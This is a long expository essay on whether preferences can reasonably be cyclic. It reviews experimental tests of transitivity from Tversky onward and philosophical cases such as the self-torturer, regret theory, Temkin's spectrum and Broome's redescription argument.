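If each φ multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum is equivalent to comparing the options' total scores, so the preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the model guarantees transitivity. With two attributes, the functions may also be curved, as long as they have the same curve up to a change of scale. A person who compares options attribute by attribute will therefore have a cycle somewhere unless her weights satisfy these fairly strict conditions, although she may never encounter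 the options involved.

### When choices vary

Every participant in these experiments sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The first participant chose a over b in 15 of 20 trials and b in the other five. To test transitivity, a researcher has to decide what such a person prefers.

Tversky's solution was to count the majority. Write p(A,B) for the probability that someone takes A when offered A and B. The condition he tested is called weak stochastic transitivity:

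if p(A,B) ≥ ½ and p(B,C) ≥ ½, then p(A,C) ≥ ½.

A person can violate this condition while having transitive preferences at every moment, even though it looks like ordinary transitivity with some allowance for noise. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks the nearer one. She teaches next to a different one each day, so her order of preference is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays.

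| Day | Order | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | ABC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wednesday | BCA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friday | CAB | Yes | No | Yes |

Consider a person who ranks three places by distance from wherever she is. Her order is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. Over many weeks she therefore takes A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but she never had a cyclic preference, since a ranking by distance can't contain a cycle. Three voters with these orders would produce the same cycle by majority vote, so Schelling's comparison between a divided person and a small committee fits her well.

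There is a better test for this kind of person. In any one transitive order, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true. Someone who switches among transitive orders, however often and in whatever proportions, therefore can't average more than two:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. The adviser scores exactly 2, so she passes. Another adviser who takes A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. He fails, although his majority choices are transitive. For three options, the triangle inequality (applied in both directions round the cycle) rules out a third of all possible combinations of probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity rules out a quarter, so the newer test isn't simply more lenient.

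Tversky's first participant chose a over c 14 times out of 20, c over e 12 times and e over a 17 times, so 43 of these 60 choices followed the cycle. Someone whose preferences varied but were transitive at every moment could be expected to make up to 40 such choices. Chance could easily produce the extra three.

Passing either test doesn't prove that someone is transitive. A person could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on half of all days, and have the reverse cycle on the other half. All three probabilities would then be one half, which satisfies both conditions, even though the person's preferences were never transitive.

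### The case against cycles

The first challenge to Tversky's result was statistical. His significance test relied on a standard distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the data violate at least one of them. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

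They then applied the triangle inequality to the same eight students. Six had choice proportions outside the permitted range, but only one was significantly outside it, and a second was borderline. They also reanalysed 107 data sets from other experiments that had pooled many people's choices. Four of these violated the triangle inequality significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce. The pooled data are weak evidence, though, because people with opposite cycles cancel each other out.

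Their own experiment is more informative. They recruited 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois without screening and had each choose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation. The gambles in the second set all had an average payout of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder, and those in the third offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Four students fell outside the permitted range in the first set and eight in the second, but only one, the same student in both sets, was significantly outside it. No student fell outside the range in the third set.

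Regenwetter and colleagues point out that two significant results in 54 tests are fewer than expected by chance. But both results came from the same student, which would happen only about once in 26 times if two false positives fell at random among the tests, and both were significant at the 1% level. This student may well have had cyclic preferences.

Failing to reject the transitive account for the other participants is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five gambles can be strictly ranked in 120 ways, and the account lets a person switch among all of these rankings in any proportions. Regenwetter and colleagues checked that their test could detect violations by simulating people with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the range the account permits. The test detected 77% of them. But someone who follows Tversky's rule with a fair amount of noise may be much closer to the edge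 of that range than these simulated people were, which would make the violation harder to detect.

Another difficulty is that participants had to pick one gamble even if they liked both equally or had no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues thought this unrealistic for gambles with awkward trade-offs, and recommended letting people say they are indifferent. Majority cycles also arise by accident most easily when choices are near fifty-fifty.

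### Separating errors from preferences

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007), Michael Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez asked many people each question only twice. They assumed that each person has a true preference on each question and sometimes reports it wrongly. If the chance of an error is e, a person's two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 32% of people contradict themselves on a question, the error rate must be 20%.

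Once the error rates are known, the researcher can estimate how many people truly hold each pattern of preferences, including the cyclic ones. The main comparison was between a, c and e. The most common ranking put e first and a last, and someone with this ranking would have to make two errors to produce Tversky's cycle. At the error rates in the first sample, that would happen about once in 100 attempts, and twice in a row about once in 10,000, so a repeated cycle is hard to attribute to carelessness.

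| Participants | How they saw the odds | Repeated Tversky's cycle | Estimated share with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 students | Numbers | 5 | 5% |
| 327 students, prizes 100 times larger | Numbers | 1 | 1% |
| 161 students | Discs and numbers | 2 | 1.8% |
| 160 students | Discs only | 4 | 5.8% |
| 139 people recruited online | Discs and numbers | 1 | 1.1% |
| 201 people recruited online | Discs only | 7 | 5.8% |

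The last column includes cycles in both directions. In the samples with discs only, the estimate of about 6% was clearly different from zero.

These shares are far below those from Tversky's screening standard, which classified about 8% of the first sample, 9% of the second and 24% of the online recruits as intransitive. Part of the gap is due to the standard itself, which probably counted many people who had just made mistakes.

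The effect of the discs suggested another explanation for the remaining cycles. Two black sectors that differ by 1/24 look much alike, so some people may have taken them for the same size and chosen the bigger prize, even if they had no rule of ignoring small differences in the odds. Birnbaum and Gutierrez favour this explanation, in which these people misjudged the gambles and might have had transitive preferences if they had seen them accurately.

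They tested it with two further choices. The first was between a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25) and a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25). The second was the same but with both chances at 95%. Someone who goes through the attributes one at a time should find the odds equal in each pair, ignore them and choose the same way both times. But most people sensibly preferred the safer gamble when the larger prize was unlikely and the riskier one when it was likely. Of the 37 students who looked intransitive by Tversky's standard, 26 switched like this on both repetitions. They were evidently combining odds and prizes, which a lexicographic semiorder doesn't allow.

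The estimates cover only a, c and e, so they would miss someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning but not a difference of 2/24. She prefers a to b and b to c because the prize is larger, but c to a because the chance of winning is better, which is a cycle. Among a, c and e, she always chooses the better chance of winning, so her preferences look transitive.

Birnbaum later extended the error model to single individuals, allowing a person's true preferences to change during a long experiment. They sometimes changed completely. In one group of 51 students, ten were completely consistent within each of two blocks of trials but gave opposite answers to all 20 questions from one block to the other. In three experiments with 136 students and three sets of gambles each, there were 333 cases in which the student's most frequent pattern of choices was the same whichever gamble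 came first. Only seven of these patterns, or 2%, were cyclic.

Regenwetter and colleagues were right that one person can move between several transitive orders, as the adviser did. But their significance test assumes that each answer is independent of the others, and that assumption fails when people hold one order for a whole block and its reverse for another.

### The case for cycles

In 1977, Rob Ranyard and Henry Montgomery each repeated Tversky's gambling experiment. More than 40 years later, Ranyard and colleagues objected that researchers had put much effort into testing transitive models but very little into testing the cyclic ones Tversky proposed. Finding that a transitive model fits the data isn't enough to favor it, because a cyclic model may fit them too.

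They simplified the additive difference model to a straight line, in which the net advantage of the bigger prize is a₀ + a₁d. Here d is again the number of steps between the gambles. A standard formula turns this advantage into a probability of choosing the bigger prize. If the line crosses zero between one step and four, the person prefers the bigger prize at some distances and the smaller prize at others, and these preferences form a cycle. For example, if it crosses at one and a half steps, the person prefers a to b and b to c, but c to a. If the line doesn't cross zero in that range, the preferences are transitive, so the same model can describe people with cyclic preferences and people with transitive ones.

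A cyclic version of this model fitted six of Tversky's eight students well. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, note that for five of these six, a model obeying weak stochastic transitivity also fitted well enough to survive Iverson and Falmagne's test. The disagreement is therefore partly about which model deserves the benefit of the doubt. They also report a reanalysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober that used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another and penalize models that could have fitted almost anything. The count for the same eight students has changed with each method:

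| Analysis of Tversky's eight students | Condition tested | Students judged to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, original test | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, corrected test | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues (2024), later corrected test | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Triangle inequality | 1, and 1 borderline |
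| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | Triangle inequality | 3 |

The three participants who violated the triangle inequality in the Bayesian analysis are the best candidates for true cycles, since switching between transitive orders doesn't easily explain their choices. If none of the ten people Tversky sent home had cyclic preferences, these three would be 17% of the original 18.

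The share was similar in the replications. Across four later experiments with Tversky's gambles, Ranyard and colleagues found strong Bayesian evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. They also compared the straight-line model with a noisy version of the lexicographic semiorder. They could make a prediction for only some participants, and for two-thirds of that subset, the best fit was one of these two models in a form that predicts majority cycles. The straight-line model did significantly better than the semiorder model for about 20% of all participants, which suggests that some people do weigh all the differences.

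These figures are several times higher than Birnbaum's, partly because the methods test for different things. Ranyard and colleagues ask which model best predicts how often a person takes each gamble over many trials, whereas Birnbaum and Gutierrez look for complete cyclic patterns that people repeat. The model-fitting also treats each trial as independent, like the tests it was meant to improve on. If people change their minds between sessions, a model of one stable cyclic preference may fit best even though the choices came from several transitive ones. The triangle inequality guards against this to some extent, but its statistical tests still depend on independence.

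### Dice that beat each other in a circle

A different route to a cycle begins with a mathematical curiosity known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Take three dice, each of which shows one of three numbers with equal probability:

- A shows 2, 4 or 9.
- B shows 1, 6 or 8.
- C shows 3, 5 or 7.

Each die averages 5. Rolling A against B has nine equally likely results, and A wins in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's numbers. B wins in five of nine against C, because its 6 beats C's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three. C wins in five of nine against A, because its 3 beats A's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat both 2 and 4. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

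Suppose the numbers on the dice are prizes in pounds, and someone always picks the die that is more likely to pay more. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though she uses no threshold and judges the odds correctly. Someone who goes by average winnings is indifferent between all three dice, so even a slight attraction to the die more likely to win could make his choices follow the same cycle.

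David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna built lotteries on this paradox for an experiment in 2018 and reported cycles in the predicted direction. Their experiment usefully complements Tversky's work because it doesn't depend on people overlooking a small difference, but it faces the same problem of interpretation. A person might picture one roll of each die and pick whichever came out higher. Her order is transitive each time, since three different numbers can always be ranked. Yet over many trials she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 5/9 of the time. These probabilities sum to 15/9, or about 1.67, so her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality. For someone who always picks the likely winner, the sum is 3, which violates both. Researchers need repeated choices from the same people to tell these two cases apart.

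### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Another well-known pattern is mostly not a cycle, though it looks like one. When people choose between a gamble with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, many take the safer gamble. When the same people are asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, many ask more for the riskier one.

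Suppose someone chooses the safe gamble over the long shot but prices the safe gamble at $5 and the long shot at $6. If each price is the sum she finds exactly as good as the gamble, her preferences are intransitive. She prefers $6 to $5, finds $5 as good as the safe gamble, prefers the safe gamble to the long shot, and finds the long shot as good as $6.

But the prices may not match what she would choose. A researcher can check by offering her a choice between $5.50 and each gamble. If she chooses the long shot over the money, the money over the safe gamble, and the safe gamble over the long shot, her preferences form a true cycle. If she takes $5.50 over the long shot she had priced at $6, she had set the price too high. Asking for a price probably draws her attention to the amount she could win, because both are sums of money.

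Tversky used this method with Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman in 1990. They attributed only a small part of the reversals to intransitivity and most of them to people overpricing the long shot. Their result is a reason to be cautious about other apparent cycles, since a researcher who combines answers to different kinds of question can easily find a cycle that nobody would show when choosing. The reversal is a form of context dependence, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to infer a single ranking from whatever people say.

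### How common are true cycles?

Some people probably have cyclic preferences. The estimate of about 6% among people who saw only discs, the student in Illinois with two significant violations and the Bayesian results are hard to explain by chance alone, though misjudged odds may account for part of that 6%. But such people are a minority, even when researchers design the gambles to produce cycles. Estimates range from about 1% to 5% when people can read the odds as numbers and researchers correct for errors. Bayesian analyses of repeated choices from discs put the share at perhaps a fifth to a quarter. The lower range seems the better guide to stable preferences about gambles that people understand, because it is based on patterns that people repeat and doesn't count a change of mind as part of a cycle. It could be somewhat too low, since it misses cycles among neighbouring gambles.

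These figures don't measure how often people have cyclic preferences about jobs, houses or holidays. Tversky's gambles were likely to produce cycles because they had two attributes that pulled in opposite directions and steps small enough to overlook. When he changed the steps, the number of students who met his standard fell from 13 to as few as six. Most sets of options that people meet by chance should produce fewer cycles than his did. However, everyday cycles would be easy to miss. Someone who has turned down one flat for a second, and the second for a third, seldom goes back to compare the third with the first.

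## Can it be reasonable to have cyclic preferences?

Only a minority of people seem to have cyclic preferences, but we can't infer from this whether they are making a mistake. Several philosophers and economists have described someone who fully understands that her preferences are cyclic and still has a good reason for each of them. A single sound example would show that rationality doesn't require transitivity, even if no such person has ever existed.

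### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 (no current) to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, but settings far apart feel different. At 1,000 the pain is so bad that she would return all $10 million to go back to 0. She knows this because she tried the whole dial beforehand.

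She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, but she also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Her preferences form a cycle because, unlike the coffee drinker, who was indifferent between neighbouring cups, the self-torturer has a strict preference at every step because of the $10,000. Quinn thought her preferences were natural. He advised choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it, rather than revising the preferences.

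Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the story contradicts itself. Suppose the woman records many times how she feels at each setting. Her answers may vary, so the record for one setting might be 82% "no discomfort" and 18% "slight discomfort". If neighbouring settings always had identical records, the record for 1,000 would be the same as the record for 0, and she would feel no pain at 1,000. At least one turn of the dial must therefore change how she can expect to feel, however fine the settings are. Similarly, most tiny rises in voltage don't change the reading on a meter that shows only whole kilovolts, but if the voltage keeps rising, one of them will change the reading from 0 to 1.

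Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, defend Alice's preferences but agree that she could tell some neighbouring settings apart by comparing each with a third. They reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and that a record of other occasions doesn't create a difference she can feel now. This reply is weak for someone who will wear the device for life, since she can use the records to estimate how often she will be in pain.

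The puzzle remains even if Alice can feel the steps. In a version by the philosopher Erik Carlson, a turn of the dial may hurt slightly more, but never enough to outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that Alice is then using a similarity rule, much like the rule behind Tversky's gambles. Neighbouring settings have similar pain and different pay, so she takes the $10,000 without asking whether it is worth the extra pain. Settings 0 and 1,000 differ greatly in both, so she considers the pain too, and it decides her choice.

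To avoid the similarity rule, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest asking Alice what sum, received or paid at setting 0, would be exactly as good to her as moving to some other setting. In their example, setting 11 brings $110,000 and a little discomfort, and she finds it as good as receiving $60,000 at setting 0. Setting 749 brings $7.49 million and constant severe pain, and she would pay up to $50,000 to avoid it. Once every setting has a price, the settings can be ranked transitively. This ranking conflicts with some of her choices at the dial, and they think she should trust the prices, because the similarity rule leaves out something she cares about. Prices can also mislead, as they did with the long-shot gambles that people overpriced, so they recommend checking the prices against her direct choices between distant settings and against prices taken from a different starting point.

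### What Quinn's defenders answer

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that Alice is misusing a rule of thumb. People who misuse one usually recognise the mistake when someone points out the cycle, but Alice can see the cycle and still not know which preference to change. A rule of thumb is also a way of estimating something else, and it isn't clear what she would be estimating. Her preferences are meant to settle which trade-offs between pain and money are acceptable to her. A critic who says they are wrong needs to explain what makes another trade-off right.

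Their best example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will worsen his pain by an amount he can't detect. It seems reasonable for him to accept, however bad his back already is. But if Barry ranks combinations of pain and money transitively, and no sum would compensate him for agony, then at some level of pain he must stop preferring to take the injection and the $100,000, even if nobody will ever make him another offer.

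The reason is simple arithmetic. If v(k) is the value of setting k to Alice, then

v(1,000) − v(0) = [v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(1,000) − v(999)].

The left side is negative, so at least one term on the right must be negative too. This argument won't persuade someone who rejects transitivity, because it assumes that each setting has a value of its own. But anyone who accepts such values must also accept that some turn isn't worth taking.

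Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, explains why that turn is so hard to find. He compares the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, five grains would be a heap. Similarly, one more turn always seems worth the money, but not every turn can be. Elson gives an example in which Alice has precise values. The money is worth 5 units per setting, and the badness of the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. By setting 16 she is worse off than at the start, but she does best at setting 10, so she refuses the eleventh turn and there is no puzzle. Real people's values are vaguer, so either there is no fact about exactly where they should stop or nobody can know it.

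Tenenbaum and Raffman rejected the comparison with heaps because Alice is asking whether a given increase in pain is worth a given sum, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that the answer to her question can be vague too, and this seems right.

The view that Barry should never refuse also has a problem. Suppose he gets a thousand such offers and believes each time that there will be no more. If he is right to accept every time, a series of reasonable choices will leave him in agony that he would give back all the money to escape. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this for a self-torturer with amnesia. But they think that Alice, who knows what is coming, must stop before the end. In their view, she has a vague project of living without too much pain, so she can reasonably refuse the money at some point even though she would prefer to take it. They therefore defend her preferences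 but think she must not act on all of them.

### Small costs that grow faster than their size

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) defends a cycle with only three options. For lunch, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. A $2 difference hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference does. Baumann gives each advantage a number and adds the numbers.

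| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred's preferences are cyclic. Baumann contrasts him with Kurt, who cares only about taste but has cyclic preferences about a banana, an apple and a peach. Baumann thinks Kurt is irrational, but that we can understand Fred because he has two criteria and his concern about money doesn't grow in proportion to the amount. Calling Fred irrational just because his preferences are intransitive would assume what is in dispute.

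With these tastes, less extreme numbers would also produce the cycle, as long as $2 matters less than 0.3 and $4 matters more than 0.6. But moving from pizza to saltimbocca costs Fred $4 whether he thinks about it in one step or two, and he gives that $4 much more weight when he thinks about it in one. Baumann explains why he might do this but doesn't thereby show that he has good reason to, and Voorhoeve and Binmore could fairly ask Fred which of the two weights he believes.

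### Counting the points on which an option is better

People can also end up with cyclic preferences by choosing whichever of two options is better on more criteria. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward reports an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is choosing between three flats she can afford.

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² (3rd) | Garden (2nd) | 5 minutes (1st) |
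| B | 70 m² (2nd) | Skyline, lake and woods (1st) | 60 minutes (3rd) |
| C | 100 m² (1st) | Brick wall (3rd) | 30 minutes (2nd) |

Suppose someone is comparing three homes, A, B and C. B is better than A in size and view, C is better than B in size and commute, and A is better than C in view and commute. Someone who prefers whichever home is better on most criteria will therefore prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Majority voting among three people can produce the same kind of cycle.

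An obvious objection is that this rule ignores how large the differences are. An extra minute on the train counts as much as an extra hour, as long as it changes the order. Thoma says that the advantages outweigh the drawbacks in each pair, which is a stronger claim than saying that they outnumber them. But if she can weigh 30 m² against 55 minutes, she can try to score each flat as a whole, and the scores will give her a transitive ranking.

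Most people seem to avoid such cycles. In 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imagined spouses, whose intelligence, looks and wealth followed the same pattern as the flats. Only 17 chose in a cycle, all in the direction the majority rule predicts. Among the other 45 students, 21 ranked the spouses by intelligence.

Sometimes people know how options rank but not how large the differences between them are. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice computer buyer who knows only how several consumer magazines rank the models. Going with the majority of magazines seems sensible, but it can produce a cycle. Almost anyone would call one option better than another if it ranked higher on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, yet even this much stricter rule can produce a cycle with only twelve options.

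Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) conclude that transitivity is a real norm but that other considerations can outweigh it. They compare choice rules that can produce cycles to rounding in arithmetic, which is reasonable when the errors matter less than the effort of an exact calculation. Such a rule may also be worth keeping because it gives a reason for choosing where the alternative is to toss a coin. That matters to a public body that has to justify its decisions.

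This is a modest claim about preferences, since someone who uses the majority rule to save effort needn't prefer each winner, just as someone who rounds 4.6 to 5 doesn't believe the two numbers are equal. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest at the end that people's choices may sometimes form cycles, but that their preferences, where they have any, never do.

### Choosing the likely winner

The rule of picking whichever gamble is more likely to pay more led to a cycle with the three dice, and the rule involves no shortcut. The economists David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy argued in 2020 that it can justify cyclic choices. They drew on the voting paradox. A person comparing two gambles can treat each possible pair of results as a vote for one or the other and choose the gamble with more votes.

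We can test this rule on an example from the statistician Colin Blyth, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit report. Read the numbers as pounds.

| Gamble | What it pays | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 for certain | £3.00 |
| B | £2 with a 60% chance, otherwise £5 | £3.20 |
| C | £1 with a 40% chance, otherwise £4 | £2.80 |

Option A pays more than option B 60% of the time, B pays more than C 64% of the time, and C pays more than A 60% of the time. Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

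Suppose she faces the choice between A and C a hundred times and wants as much money as possible. She takes C every time because it is more likely to pay more. On average she ends up with £280 instead of the £300 she would have had from A, and she gets less than £300 about nine times out of ten. When C pays more than A, the difference is £1, but when it pays less, the difference is £2. Her rule leaves out the size of these differences in each round, but they affect her total. If she had made a single choice for all hundred rounds, the same rule would have led her to take A.

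A defender can say that she will choose only once, or that she doesn't care about the total. Blyth thought it was reasonable to want the option most likely to turn out better than the other. John Pratt, another statistician, replied that if a plausible criterion conflicts with an axiom, the criterion may be at fault. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth that people have a right to pursue whatever they like, but they doubt that many people want what he describes. For example, a diner would rather eat a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

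The rule makes sense when a fixed prize goes to the winner. If runner A is likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, a gambler should back A against B, B against C and C against A. But her preferences aren't cyclic, because she only wants the best chance of winning her bet, and backing A against B is a different bet from backing A against C. The rule would produce cyclic preferences only if she cared, for its own sake, about her choice beating the option she turned down. Edward gives the example of a princess who chooses between suitors by asking who would win a boxing match. Her choices run in a circle if the boxing records do, but it is fair to ask why she would choose a husband that way.

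### Regret

One reason to care about the option you turned down is that you may wish you had taken it. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built a theory of choice on this idea in 1982. They start with the value an outcome has when a person receives it without choosing it. They then lower that value for regret if the rejected option would have turned out better, or raise it for rejoicing if the rejected option would have turned out worse.

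Suppose option A gives aⱼ and option B gives bⱼ if state j occurs, and that state has probability pⱼ. The function R gives the regret or rejoicing that comes with a difference of a certain size, with R(0) = 0. Let

Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

She prefers A to B when the sum of pⱼQ(aⱼ − bⱼ) over all states is positive. If R is a straight line, so is Q, and she maximises expected utility. Loomes and Sugden suggest that Q curves upwards as the difference grows, so that one large regret counts for more than two regrets half its size.

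Bar-Hillel and Margalit give three gambles that depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Suppose for simplicity that she feels no rejoicing and that her regret is the square of the amount she missed out on, with all amounts in hundreds of dollars. Then Q(1) = 1 + 1 = 2 and Q(2) = 2 + 4 = 6, and for losses Q(−1) = −2 and Q(−2) = −6. B pays 2 more than A in state 1 and 1 less in each of the other states, so she prefers B to A by (6 − 2 − 2)/3 = 2/3. By the same calculation she prefers C to B and A to C. Her preferences are cyclic, although each gamble gives her a one-in-three chance of each of $100, $200 and $300. If Q curved the other way, so that two small differences outweighed a large one, the cycle would run in the opposite direction.

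People disagree about whether avoiding regret is a good reason for a choice. Loomes and Sugden presented their theory as an account of rational choice, whereas others used similar models only to describe what people do. A critic can argue that a sensible bet is not worth regretting just because it lost. A defender can answer that regret is unpleasant whether or not it is justified, so it is worth avoiding, just as someone afraid of flying has a reason to take the train. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people who train themselves to feel less regret may get better outcomes, leaving feelings aside.

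If the unpleasant feeling is what matters, the gambler's preferences are less clearly cyclic. "$100 after missing $300" is then a different outcome from "$100 after missing $200", so the gambler may not face the same options in each pair. Whether a defender of transitivity may redescribe the options this way is a separate question.

A stock market example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit has a related weakness. You would rather gain $800 on shares you bought yesterday than $900 on shares you had forgotten, because you feel clever. You would rather have that $900 than gain $1,000 on shares when you have just sold half of them, because you would regret the sale. Yet you would rather have the $1,000 than the $800. If feeling clever and avoiding regret were each worth a fixed sum, each would have to be worth more than $100. Together they would be worth more than $200, so you would prefer the $800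 to the $1,000. The cycle therefore depends on how you compare the feelings with the money, as in Fred's lunch, and not on regret alone.

### Is "better than" itself transitive?

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels go further and argue that one thing can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Their cases use a spectrum, such as a series of pains that begins with a year of extreme torture. Each later pain is a tenth less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long. Most people would say that the second pain is worse than the first, and each new pain seems worse than the one before it. After 44 steps the pain is less than 1% as intense as the torture, perhaps no worse than an itch, but it lasts more than 17 trillion years. Many people still think that the itch is better than the year of torture. If all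 these judgements are right, "worse than" is cyclic.

This resembles the self-torturer's dial, but the conclusion is about value, not about what anyone prefers. If that conclusion is true, a person who correctly prefers the better outcome in every comparison will have cyclic preferences.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, argues that this is impossible because of what comparatives mean. If one tree is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, we know without measuring them that the first must be taller than the third. Broome holds that the same is true of "more F than" for any F, and that "better than" just means "more good than". On this view, the spectrum proves that at least one of our judgements about pain is mistaken. He also thinks we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers, and nobody can imagine 17 trillion years.

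Temkin answers that a comparison of two outcomes may depend on factors that matter only for that pair. For neighbouring pains, total suffering matters most. Between torture and an itch, the difference in kind matters more, and adding up the itching seems irrelevant. "Better than" would then be more like "west of" than "taller than". New York is west of London, Tokyo is west of New York, and London is west of Tokyo, if you take the shorter way round each time. A follower of Broome can reply that a relation like this isn't betterness at all, but that would settle only what the word "better" means, and we would still want to know which outcome to choose.

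Temkin and Rachels, who reject transitivity, must accept that outcomes have no overall amounts of goodness by which to rank them, and that a set of outcomes may contain no best one. Anyone who keeps transitivity must reject a judgement that most people find obvious. Either a mild itch can be worse than a year of torture if it lasts long enough, or somewhere on the spectrum a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long is not worse than the pain before it. Vagueness makes the second option easier to accept, because nobody has to say where this happens.

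Broome's argument is also only about betterness, so it rules out cyclic preferences only for people who prefer what they judge to be better. Alice could accept the argument and still have her cyclic preferences, but some of them would then go against her own view of what is better for her.

### Refuting the requirement or finding it costly

If Temkin and Rachels are right, rational preferences need not be transitive, however carefully a person thinks or calculates. Quinn's case would also refute the transitivity requirement, provided that Alice has good reason for each turn of the dial and for preferring 0 to 1,000. Baumann's case would refute it if Fred can reasonably give the same $4 different weights. Regret and the wish to beat the rejected option would refute it only if the options stay the same from one pair to the next.

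Deciding by a majority of criteria or by the similarity rule doesn't threaten the transitivity requirement in this way. These cases show that a transitive ranking can take more time, information or effort than it is worth. Someone who could spare more of these would have no reason to keep the cycle, just as someone with a calculator has little reason to round. Bar-Hillel and Margalit can therefore call transitivity a real norm and still excuse people who break it.

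Barry's injection is the hardest case for those who want to keep the requirement. They have to say that at some level of pain he should turn down $100,000 to avoid a change he can't feel, and that is hard to believe whichever level they choose. But Alice's preferences have a worse consequence for her. Wherever she stops the dial, she would prefer another setting, so she can't use her preferences to decide where to stop.

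## Does describing the options more fully remove the inconsistency?

The regretful gambler's cycle disappears if we count "$100 after missing $300" and "$100 after missing $200" as different outcomes. Defenders of transitivity can answer many supposed counterexamples this way, by including everything the chooser cares about in the description of each option and then checking whether a cycle remains.

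### Maurice's holiday

John Broome examined this defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using a man called Maurice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells the example. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, and he would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. Writing H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are

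H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice can reply that he has four options in mind, not three. Staying home when he could have gone to Rome (Hᵣ) is fine, but staying home when he could have gone mountaineering (Hₘ) is cowardly. All his preferences then fit a single ranking:

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ.

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent Maurice's new ranking. He makes the same choices as before, but "home" no longer has to be both at the top and at the bottom.

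The new ranking also puts Hᵣ above M, but Maurice can never be offered that choice, because staying home when mountaineering is available means turning it down, which is Hₘ. So the redescription makes his preferences consistent by including a preference he can never act on.

### When no option appears twice

Maurice has a reason for his distinction, but the method works just as well without one. We could label every option with the alternative offered with it, so that H/R means "home, when Rome was the alternative".

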